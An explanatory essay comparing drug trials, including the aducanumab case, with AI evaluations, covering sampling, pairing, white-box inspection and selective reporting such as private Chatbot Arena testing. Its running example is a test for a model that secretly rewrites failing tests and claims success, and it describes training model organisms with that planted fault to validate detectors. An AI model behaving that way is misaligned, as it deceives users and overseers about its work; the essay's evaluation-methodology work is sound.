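# Cheap, repeatable and white-box testing: what AI evaluators can do that clinical trialists cannot

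## How drug trials and AI evaluations gather evidence

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that measures whether a treatment works and what harm it does. An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, and produces a score or a finding. Most of these models are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce text and that can operate other software if someone connects them to it. Both trials and evaluations inform decisions about release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trial results before it lets a company sell a new drug, and AI developers run evaluations before they offer a new model to the public.

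Trialists and evaluators often cannot measure what they care about most, such as how long patients will live or how a model will behave across millions of conversations, so they measure something easier to observe. But evaluators can do much more with what they test. A patient goes through a course of treatment once, over months, and doctors see little of what happens inside the body. An evaluator can copy a model, restart it from the same point, and sometimes examine its internal workings.

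### How a drug trial works

A drug's effect on a patient is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the patient's health after taking the drug and Y(0) is the same patient's health over the same months without it. Nobody observes both. Comparing the patient's health before and after treatment is a poor substitute, because diseases improve and worsen on their own. Comparing people who chose the drug with people who did not is no better, because whatever led to their choice, such as worse symptoms or a more attentive doctor, may also affect how they fare.

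A randomised trial estimates a drug's average effect across patients, not its effect on each one. The trialist assigns patients by chance to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, severity or anything else about the patients, including things nobody has thought to measure, the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The difference between their average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the average of Y(1) − Y(0). Most trialists also blind the trial, so neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who received the drug.

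Luck remains, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients: to halve the error, the trialist needs four times as many. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, gave the assumptions behind two trials that the drug company Biogen ran. The planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points on an 18-point dementia scale, among patients whose changes would vary with a standard deviation of 1.92. A textbook formula for the number of patients in each group comes close to their answer:

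n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 1.92² / 0.5² ≈ 310

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for a false positive and 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. If 30% of patients drop out, the number needed in each group rises from 310 to about 440. The planners chose 450 for each group, then raised it to 535 when patients varied more than they had assumed.

Most of a trial's cost comes from its patients. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, by Moore, Heyward and colleagues, covers 225 pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence of benefit, for 101 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. The median trial enrolled 495 patients and cost an estimated $19 million, with a median of $41,413 per patient. The median per drug was $48 million. These figures were modelled with the industry's cost-estimating software and exclude what the company itself spends on design,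 contract monitoring and the medication. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* reports other published medians of up to $200 million for a single phase 3 trial (the large, late kind that usually serves as pivotal). The much larger sums cited in debates about drug prices are for developing a new drug, including the cost of capital and of drugs that failed. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, put the median for this at $708 million.

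Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, found a median of 24 weeks to the main measurement in pivotal trials from 2015 to 2017, which is roughly how long a trialist follows each patient. The whole trial takes longer, presumably because recruitment is slow. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on trials in chronic lung disease, gives about 38 months for a phase 3 trial.

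Some outcomes would take longer still. In osteoporosis the outcome that matters is a broken bone, and even patients at high risk break bones rarely. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, reports that phase 3 trials there typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A measurement of bone density would give an answer much sooner. It would be a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Zhang and colleagues counted surrogates as the main endpoint in 59.3% of the pivotal trials from 2015 to 2017. (They also found that 82.2% of those trials randomised their patients, so the textbook design is common without being universal.)

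Regulators accept surrogates mainly to save time for people who are seriously ill. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can act to remove the drug if that trial fails to confirm it, as Cavazzoni explained in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* when she headed the agency's drug centre.

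### The aducanumab case

Cavazzoni was writing about aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It clears amyloid beta, a protein that builds up as plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but researchers did not know whether clearing the plaques would slow the disease. In 2015 Biogen began two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which treated 1,638 and 1,647 patients. The trials randomly assigned each patient to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo, given every four weeks for 76 weeks. Raters scored each patient's memory and daily functioning. They took no part in the patients' care and did not know about side effects that might reveal who was receiving the drug.

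The plan for both trials included a futility analysis, an early look at partial data to see whether a trial still has a chance of success. Statisticians outside the company used the results so far to calculate the probability that the final analysis would show a significant benefit. The trials would count as futile if this probability was below 20% for every dose in both. To predict the remaining patients' results, the statisticians pooled the data from EMERGE and ENGAGE, assuming that the drug had about the same effect in both. The probabilities were all below 20%, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

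The assumption was wrong. In the interim data, patients on the high dose declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. When Budd Haeberlein and colleagues redid the forecast with each trial's own data, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE. Under the original rule, both trials would have continued. Biogen then analysed everything its sites had collected up to the day before the announcement, about 65% more observations than the futility analysis used. In EMERGE, the high-dose group declined by 0.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69), or 22%, less than the placebo group. In ENGAGE, it declined by 0.03 points more.

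Amyloid fell in both trials. At the high dose, the reduction was only 16.5% smaller in ENGAGE than in EMERGE, yet ENGAGE showed no clinical benefit. A change of dose partway through may partly explain this difference. Biogen raised the high dose for carriers of a particular gene variant, about two-thirds of the participants, and the change reached more patients in EMERGE because that trial had enrolled more slowly. The explanation is reasonable, but Biogen arrived at it after seeing the results, and testing it would mean giving a new set of patients the full dose from the start.

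Reviewers inside the FDA reached opposite conclusions from the same data, according to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023). The clinical reviewers thought the EMERGE result was robust. The statistical reviewers pointed out, among other things, that the placebo group had declined more in EMERGE than in ENGAGE (1.74 points against 1.56), which could have made the drug look better than it was. Dickson and colleagues side with the clinical reviewers. They reply that the placebo groups showed no such consistent pattern on the other scales and that the low dose performed about equally in both trials. They also argue that the statistical reviewers misread the order in which the trial plan let Biogen test its secondary endpoints, and Budd Haeberlein and colleagues' description of the plan supports them. But ENGAGE still failed.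 The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The agency's outside advisers also declined to treat the one successful trial as the primary evidence for approval.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used the accelerated route, which its advisers had not discussed, with the fall in amyloid as the surrogate. FDA's *Aducanumab (marketed as Aduhelm) Information* describes the link from a surrogate of this kind to clinical benefit as "expected, but not established". The agency required Biogen to run a confirmatory trial, ENVISION, which Biogen (2022) expected to take four years. In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end ENVISION so that it could put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments, and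 said that the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy. Another amyloid antibody, lecanemab, had by then won full FDA approval, which counts in favour of amyloid as a surrogate. Whether aducanumab itself slows the disease remains in dispute, because settling it required another trial lasting years, which Biogen did not complete.

### How an AI evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will cheat on programming tasks it cannot complete honestly. The example is invented, but the steps are ordinary. The evaluator begins by writing items, which are individual questions, tasks or scenarios. In this case, the items are 200 programming tasks, each with an automatic test that the model's program has to pass. The evaluator has planted an error in every test so no correct program can pass it. An honest model would report the error, while a dishonest one might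 rewrite the test without saying so and claim that everything works.

The prompt, which is the text the model receives, comes next. It contains the task and standing instructions about the model's role and the format of its answer. The evaluator has to choose one of many wordings that would work.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator also needs a harness, the software that surrounds the model during the test. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. It also controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see, how many times the model may retry, and how much time or money it may spend. A better harness can enable a model to complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

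Then the evaluator starts a run, one attempt by the model at one item. At each step the model computes a number z for every word it might produce next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a word at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the draw:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

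If there are only two possible words, with z equal to 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, where by convention the software always picks the most likely word. At temperatures above zero, two runs of the same item can differ at an early word and end very differently, for example with an honest report in one and a doctored test in the other. So the evaluator reruns each item, say ten times, for 2,000 runs in total. For short tasks like these, that may take an afternoon, though some evaluations take far longer.

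A simple program can check whether the test file changed in each run. Checking whether the model admitted the change is harder to automate, and reading 2,000 transcripts is tedious. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output against written criteria. The judge has its own prompt and settings, and it makes mistakes. If the grading finds 60 runs in which the model changed the test and didn't admit it, the score is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%. That score is the result of one specification, meaning a complete set of choices of model, prompt, settings, harness, scoring and analysis. An equally defensible specification might have given 1% or 8%.

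Everything so far needs only black-box access, in which the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). An evaluator might search the activations for a pattern that appears when the model detects the planted error, strengthen that pattern during a run, which researchers call steering, and see whether the cheating changes. Medicine has no method this direct. In EMERGE and ENGAGE, Biogen tracked amyloid with repeated brain scans in about a third of the patients and compared spinal fluid before and after treatment in 131 people out of more than 3,000.

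The 3%, however, is still a surrogate. It comes from 200 artificial tasks, and the developer wants to know how often the model will deceive people who rely on it for real work. The list of relevant outcomes for a general-purpose model is also open-ended, whereas the Alzheimer's trialists knew they were looking for slower decline. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that brought together experts on the FDA and on AI, concluded that FDA-style testing suits particular applications best. For the base models underneath them, it concluded that identifying every possible harm in advance by testing might be intractable.

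Views differ on whether easier testing makes a score a safer basis for releasing a model than a surrogate endpoint is for approving a drug. One view is that it does, because evaluators can repeat a test, vary one thing at a time and look inside the model in ways that trialists can't with patients. A second is that easy reruns lead to false findings, since a team that can try hundreds of specifications will get some striking results by luck. A third is that the number of runs is irrelevant, because more runs make the score more precise but no better at predicting how the model behaves in use.

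## The case that AI models are easier to test than patients

Researchers who study the inside of AI models have made this case most fully, by comparing their work with neuroscience. Chris Olah gave the standard list of advantages in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which he wrote because he was struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's". Olah now works at the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts him among the first people to try to study systematically what happens inside neural networks. Language models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers it receives from others and passes on a result.

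Olah was writing about understanding networks, not drug trials, but his comparison applies more strongly to trials because a trialist sees even less of a patient's brain than a neuroscientist sees of a laboratory animal's. Supporters of the comparison claim four advantages for AI testing: inspection, low cost, unlimited sampling and exact control.

### Inspection

Olah can record every neuron in a network as it responds to millions of images, whereas a neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons while it looks at a limited number of images. His recordings contain no noise, and the neurons don't fatigue. If he missed something, he can "record again from the exact same neurons". He also has the weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. Neuroscientists are still struggling to map which neurons in a brain are connected, and a complete map would not tell them how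 strong the connections are.

Researchers can intervene in a model by switching a single neuron off, forcing it on or rewriting its connections. Olah's examples include an image generator that left out trees after researchers switched off certain neurons, and a game-playing program that could no longer detect one type of enemy but kept its other skills. Another method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron responds to dogs' heads. If only an eye appears, the neuron probably responds to eyes, and it responded to photographs of dogs only because they contain eyes.

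Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars, and anyone can check by examining the same neuron. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because the probe has to be removed or the animal dies.

Some of Olah's numbers make AI models look easier to study than they now are. He compares about 1,000 neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough to study one by one, with 150 million in the corresponding part of the human brain. The first figure is small because image networks of this type reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. The language models that evaluators now test have billions of weights, which nobody studies individually.

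Having access to a model's weights is different from understanding them. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which contains everything but has to be reverse engineered. Neuroscience is a cautionary example. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that neuroscientists have become much better at recording brain activity over the past decade, yet a theory of how that activity produces intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

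*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that brains have so far been easier to interpret than networks, despite all the advantages on Olah's list. It describes a thought experiment in which a researcher studies a collection of alien AI systems that cannot be copied, paused or rerun. The researcher has only 1960s technology and can insert at most ten electrodes into each system, all much larger than the circuits to be measured. James Olds and Peter Milner worked in roughly this way in 1953 when they found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, though most people would expect to learn almost nothing under such conditions. The essay acknowledges that the brain results may be less impressive than they look, and that more people have spent more time on brains.

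For testing, though, the rat experiment supports Olah's view. Olds and Milner had no theory of the whole brain, but they needed only a place to intervene and a behaviour to watch. An evaluator with white-box access has plenty of both.

### Low cost

If a run costs a dollar, the 2,000 runs in the earlier example of a model that cheats on programming tasks cost less than a twentieth of the $41,413 that the median pivotal drug trial spends on each patient. (Long tasks that involve many tools cost far more.)

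Because AI tests are cheap to rerun, evaluators can correct their mistakes. To find out whether the change of dose explained the conflict between EMERGE and ENGAGE, Biogen would have had to treat new patients for another year and a half. An evaluator who suspects that a time limit was too short in one of two conflicting tests can lengthen it and rerun both.

Olah also notes, at the end of his list, that he does not have to decide whether an experiment is worth an animal's suffering or get approval from an ethics board. He still thinks people should ask whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. A trialist may not give patients a treatment to find out how badly it harms them, but evaluators routinely do the equivalent, since they design many test items to make a model fail.

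### Unlimited sampling

Each run starts from the same weights and, unless the harness stores something, with no trace of earlier runs. People are different, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out: they cannot completely forget what they thought before, and doctors cannot undo a treatment to see what would happen the second time. Evaluators can therefore measure how much one subject's response to one situation varies by chance. Wang, a researcher at Meta, separates this variation from the differences between items:

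total variance = variance between items + average variance between runs of the same item

The 60 dishonest runs in the cheating example could come from six tasks on which the model cheated in all ten runs, or from 60 tasks on which it cheated once. If it's six tasks, the evaluator should look for what they have in common, because a user whose work resembles them will meet the problem constantly. If it's 60, cheating is a small risk spread over many kinds of work. An evaluator who ran each task only once could not tell the two cases apart. Most drug trials are limited to the equivalent of a single run, so an average benefit may hide a large benefit to a few patients and none to the rest.

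Sampling also reveals rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator who makes 3,000 independent runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). In a drug trial of the median size, 495 patients, the chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 would be 39%, even if every patient got the drug.

### Exact control

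Random assignment makes two groups of patients alike on average. An evaluator can make the two sides of a comparison the same in every respect but one, by loading the same model twice and changing one sentence in the prompt. That gives the evaluator both Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without the treatment, for the same subject facing the same task. (Each of them is one random draw if the temperature is above zero, and in practice some variation can remain even at zero.)

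A crossover trial, in which each patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn, approximates testing both on the same patient in the same state. It works when the condition is stable and the drug's effects wear off. It would fail in Alzheimer's disease because the patient would decline between the first treatment and the second.

Suppose the evaluator in the cheating example now has 500 scenarios and wants to know whether the model cheats less when the prompt includes the sentence "A colleague will review your changes." The evaluator runs each scenario once without the sentence and once with it. These are invented results:

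| | Cheats with the sentence | Does not cheat with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats without the sentence | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Does not cheat without it | 15 | 395 | 410 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Cheating falls from 18% to 14%, a difference of 4 points. Whether this could be luck depends on the variance of the difference. Write A for the result of a scenario without the sentence and B for the result with it, counting 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise:

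Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is 0.148 for A and 0.120 for B. The covariance is the share of scenarios in which the model cheated both times minus the share we would expect if the two results were unrelated, which is 0.11 − 0.18 × 0.14 = 0.085.

If the evaluator had used one set of 500 scenarios without the sentence and a different set of 500 with it, the covariance would be zero and the variance 0.268. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root would give a standard error of 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.5 to 8.5, so the evaluator could not rule out that the sentence had no effect. With the same scenarios in both conditions, the variance is 0.098, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7. To get the same precision from two independent groups, the evaluator would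 need about 1,360 scenarios in each, or 2,720 runs instead of 1,000.

Some scenarios tempt the model more than others, and they tend to do so with or without the extra sentence. Comparing each scenario with itself removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that randomness within each run remains, because the model samples its words independently in the two runs. Averaging several runs of each scenario reduces this randomness.

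Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by an amount that depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate. Miller, who works at Anthropic, considers two models whose scores on each question are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. By his formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,450 questions per model if the models answer different questions, and about 727 if they answer the same ones. (Miller's text gives 969 instead of 727 because it reduces the variance by a third, while his formula reduces it by half.) A correlation of 0.5 seems about right. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's scores alone, which is half of what two independent groups would give.

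Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance threshold in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over repeated runs together reduce this to 2 to 4 points. These figures are for different models. Two copies of one model that differ by a sentence should be more alike in which problems they tend to fail, and Wang expects larger gains for such similar pairs.

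For the aducanumab trials, the textbook formula gives about 310 patients in each group before allowing for dropouts. If the planners could have copied each patient once and treated only one of the two, they would have needed 155 patients in total, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the changes in the treated and untreated copies.

### Treated and untreated copies

A developer can also test a more drastic treatment than an extra sentence by retraining one copy of a model, leaving another alone and comparing them. In *Model Medicine*, Jihoon Jeong (2026), a researcher with a medical degree who works at a South Korean science institute, proposes studying faults in AI models as doctors study disease. Jeong argues that identical copies give "perfect control over confounding variables", which are factors other than the treatment that might explain a difference in outcome. According to the paper,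 tests of treatments on models could therefore be more rigorous than trials on people, "provided the diagnostic instruments are valid".

Jeong's main example concerns instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow requests. He compared three small models, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, before and after tuning. He gave each version the words "The capital of France is" and altered its internal components one at a time, by silencing a component, amplifying it or replacing its output with an average. He then counted how often the most likely next word changed. Each alteration lasted for one pass through the model and left the weights intact.

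| Model | Most likely word before tuning | Most likely word after tuning | Disturbances that changed it, before | Disturbances that changed it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "a" (20.7%) | "Paris" (20.2%) | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Paris" (24.4%) | "Paris" (69.8%) | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | "Paris" (45.1%) | "Paris" (51.1%) | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

After tuning, it was easier to make Gemma change its answer, harder to make Llama do so, and no different for Qwen. An ordinary test would not have shown these differences, because all three tuned models answer correctly. According to Jeong, if a model already has some machinery for recalling a fact, tuning strengthens it. Otherwise, tuning builds that machinery from scratch, and the result is fragile.

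The case is a weaker demonstration of the method than Jeong suggests. He used versions that the three companies had released, and each company tunes its models with its own data and methods. The three models therefore did not receive the same treatment, and the different outcomes may be due as much to the tuning as to the architectures. Separating the two would require tuning untuned copies of all three models in the same way. The case also relies on a single prompt, and the untuned Gemma had not answered "Paris", so it had no correct answer to disrupt.

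### Subjects with a known fault

When a test finds no cheating, the model may be honest or the test may have missed it. Doctors face the same problem with a new diagnostic test, so they try it on people already known to be ill from other evidence. They cannot make people ill to check the test, except in a few studies that infect volunteers with treatable diseases.

Evaluators can copy a model and train the copy until it has a fault of their choosing, such as rewriting failed tests and hiding that it did so. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Jeong classes this work as experimental pathology. Evaluators can also use it to check his proviso about valid instruments.

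Suppose a developer prepares 20 models with the fault and 20 without it, varying the training so that they are not all the same model, and hands them unlabelled to the team that runs the test. The team flags 16 of the faulty models and 3 of the sound ones. The test then catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm 15% of the time. Now a new model passes. If the developer had thought there was a 10% chance that it had the fault, the chance is now

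(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 2.5%

Nobody could do this for amyloid, because it would have required patients in whom doctors had slowed Alzheimer's disease by a known amount, to see whether the plaques changed correspondingly. However, the 2.5% depends on the assumption that accidental faults are as easy to find as those planted by a developer. Planted faults may be cruder, or may leave traces of the training that produced them.

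### Many copies of one model

Copies make comparisons within a model exact, but they don't increase the number of models tested. Miller deals with a similar problem among test questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of the questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of the score tripled. If the scores in a group always rise and fall together, the whole group counts as one observation. The same applies to runs of a single model when the claim is about AI models in general, because even ten thousand runs come from one subject.

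Clinical trialists test a sample of patients to learn about other people, who will differ from those tested. When the decision is whether to release a particular AI model, evaluators can test the same model that the public will use, so they only need to sample the range of situations in which it will be used.

Claims about models in general require testing more than one model. Jeong also ran a simulated economy in which AI agents trade and compete to survive. Agents based on the model Mistral survived 95% of the time when their instructions cast them as citizens and 15% when cast as merchants. The role made hardly any difference to agents based on Anthropic's Haiku. A researcher who tested only one of these models and generalized from it would have been wrong about the other.

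Olah gives a reason to hope that models have more in common than this. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he describes different networks learning the same features and connecting them with the same weights, which he calls universality. Some of the simpler visual features also resemble ones that neuroscientists have found in people. If language models are that similar, a finding about one is evidence about the rest, but Jeong's scans suggest they are not. Llama did most of its processing in its first two layers, Gemma spread its processing evenly and Qwen fell in between, so which model looked abnormal depended on which one Jeong used as the standard. His measurements are coarse and cover three small models, but those are language models, whereas Olah's examples come mainly from vision. Jeong's solution is to compare each model with itself.

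Test results for an AI model can go out of date within months because developers replace their models, whereas a drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial. Before tuning, Gemma withstood every disturbance Jeong tried, but the tuned version did not. Other findings did carry over. Removing one particular component wrecked Llama's output to almost the same degree before and after tuning. An evaluator cannot tell in advance which findings will last, and so has to rerun the tests on each new version.

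## The case that cheap reruns weaken the evidence

An evaluator who can rerun a test on every new version of a model can also rerun it until the result comes out as hoped. This can happen without dishonesty. Rewording a confusing prompt, lengthening a tight time limit and discarding a few garbled answers are all sensible repairs, but each also gives the evaluator a chance to move the score.

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the risk of a false finding depends on how many defensible choices a researcher has and how much time and money it takes to try each one. Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, writes about experiments that treat language models as participants and give them economic games, moral dilemmas or puzzles. Studies of people offer plenty of choices, but the cost of recruiting and paying participants limits how many a researcher can try. A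 standard benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with fixed scoring, is cheap to run but leaves fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents offer many choices, and each one takes seconds to try and costs cents.

In the earlier example of a model that cheats on programming tasks, suppose the evaluator considers five wordings of the prompt, three temperatures, two time limits, two LLM judges and two ways of counting runs that timed out. That makes 120 specifications, but only 30 need new runs, because a different judge or counting rule can use the same transcripts. At a dollar a run and 2,000 runs each, all 30 cost $60,000. Thirty versions of the median pivotal drug trial would cost about $570 million.

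### One effect, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro used anchoring to demonstrate the problem. Anchoring is the pull that a number people have just seen exerts on their next estimate. People who are asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles then guess a greater length than people who are asked about 500 miles. Psychologists have replicated this many times. On the usual index, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

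She tested nine models from three families (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama) on five estimation questions. She also varied the system prompt, which gave the model a human persona, offered it an incentive or was absent. The anchor was at a low, medium or high distance, and it reached the model in one of three ways, for example inside a comparison or as an incidental detail. Finally, she analysed the answers with and without outliers. The number of combinations is

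9 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,430

The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defended the choice of specification each time. Finding the same bias in three different models might not show that the result is robust, because a researcher who tested nine models could choose which three to report from 84 possible combinations.

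A range shows only the two most extreme results, and 2,430 attempts will produce some strange ones. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in how the models behave, such as Llama anchoring when Gemini doesn't, or distant anchors working differently from close ones. A researcher who accurately reports one of these differences errs only by generalizing too far. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

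Cheap reruns make chance findings easy to expose, because a chance finding will probably disappear when someone reruns the same specification with fresh items. A fragile finding comes back every time under the original prompt but disappears under another. The ease of exposing chance findings partly answers Vaccaro. It also bears on her dispute with the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who doubt the value of preregistration (publicly fixing the hypotheses and methods beforehand) when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that researchers who share their code let others repeat only the specification they reported, not the ones they tried and dropped. Her reply is good for fragile findings but weaker for chance findings, although somebody still has to do the rerun, and busy reviewers seldom will.

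### What luck does to repeated tests

Suppose that an evaluator tries 20 changes to the prompt and none of them makes any difference to how often the model cheats. At the usual 5% threshold, each test still has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Half of the false positives would show less cheating. If the evaluator wants that result, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Tests that share a model and items usually aren't independent, which tends to lower both this chance and the chance of a false positive in either direction. If all 20 tests always agreed, the latter would be 5%.

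Selection also inflates scores. Suppose a team builds 20 equally good variants of a harness and measures each with a standard error of 2 points, about what 625 questions give for a model that answers half of them correctly. The highest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning variant will look about 2 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 points better than it is, even if every test is run correctly.

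An evaluator can make the same kind of error with a single comparison by testing it repeatedly as the data arrive. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 500 scenarios, tests for significance after every 100 and stops at the first significant result. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test includes the data from the earlier ones. Biogen's early look at EMERGE and ENGAGE didn't carry this risk because it was a futility analysis, which allows a trial to be stopped for failing but not for succeeding.

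| Number of tries or looks | At least one false positive in that many independent tests | Inflation of the best of that many equal variants (standard error 2 points) | False positive when checking one test that many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.1 points | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 points | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 3.1 points | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 points | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 4.5 points | 32% |

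Larger tests don't reduce the percentages in the table, because the 5% threshold applies at any sample size, but they do make the errors smaller. With 16 times as much data, the standard error falls from 2 points to 0.5, and the best of 20 variants looks only 0.9 points too good. The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, reaching about 6.5 points for a thousand variants at the original 2-point standard error. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore be misled less if they test a few specifications thoroughly than if they test many briefly. The extra data should include new items where possible, because rerunning the same tasks averages out only the variation between runs.

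### Choices made after seeing the data

These calculations apply to a researcher who runs many tests. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that a researcher who runs only one can have the same problem, which they called the garden of forking paths.

Suppose an evaluator compares two versions of a model on short and long programming tasks and sees that they differ mainly on the long ones. That seems plausible, since long tasks give a model more opportunities to cheat, so the evaluator runs a single test, on the long tasks, and finds a significant difference. But if the difference had appeared on short tasks, the evaluator would have tested those instead and found an equally good explanation. With equal numbers of short and long tasks and no real difference between the versions, the true false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%, the same as for someone who ran both tests and reported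 the more significant result. With four kinds of task it is 19%.

A researcher who fishes for a result by running many tests can count them and report the number. When a researcher chooses the analysis after seeing the data, a problem known as "forking paths", the relevant count includes tests they would have run if the data had looked different, and nobody has a record of those. A researcher can therefore run only one analysis, say so honestly, and still report a chance finding.

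In studies of people, researchers usually fix the materials before collecting data, so most of the choices that the data can influence come in the analysis. With language models, the data can influence the materials too. Vaccaro notes that researchers often rewrite a prompt in response to the model's answers, which blurs the line between a pilot and the experiment. An evaluator who wants to catch a model cheating will naturally keep editing the scenario until the model cheats.

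Forking paths are a problem even in psychology, where each attempt costs researchers far more than it costs an AI evaluator. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of published psychology experiments in 2015, 36% of the replications gave significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Small samples and journals' preference for positive results contributed to the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of forking paths alone.

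### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection among AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that LMArena let developers test several unreleased variants privately and publish the score of only one. From January to March 2025 they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the later conference version adds that one developer tested 27 variants before it made public a model that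 took second place. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted one Cohere model to LMArena twice under different names, without telling LMArena, to see how much scores could differ by luck. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

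LMArena correctly answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues knew that the copies were identical. Chance put them four places apart, and a developer who may publish only the higher score benefits from that chance difference.

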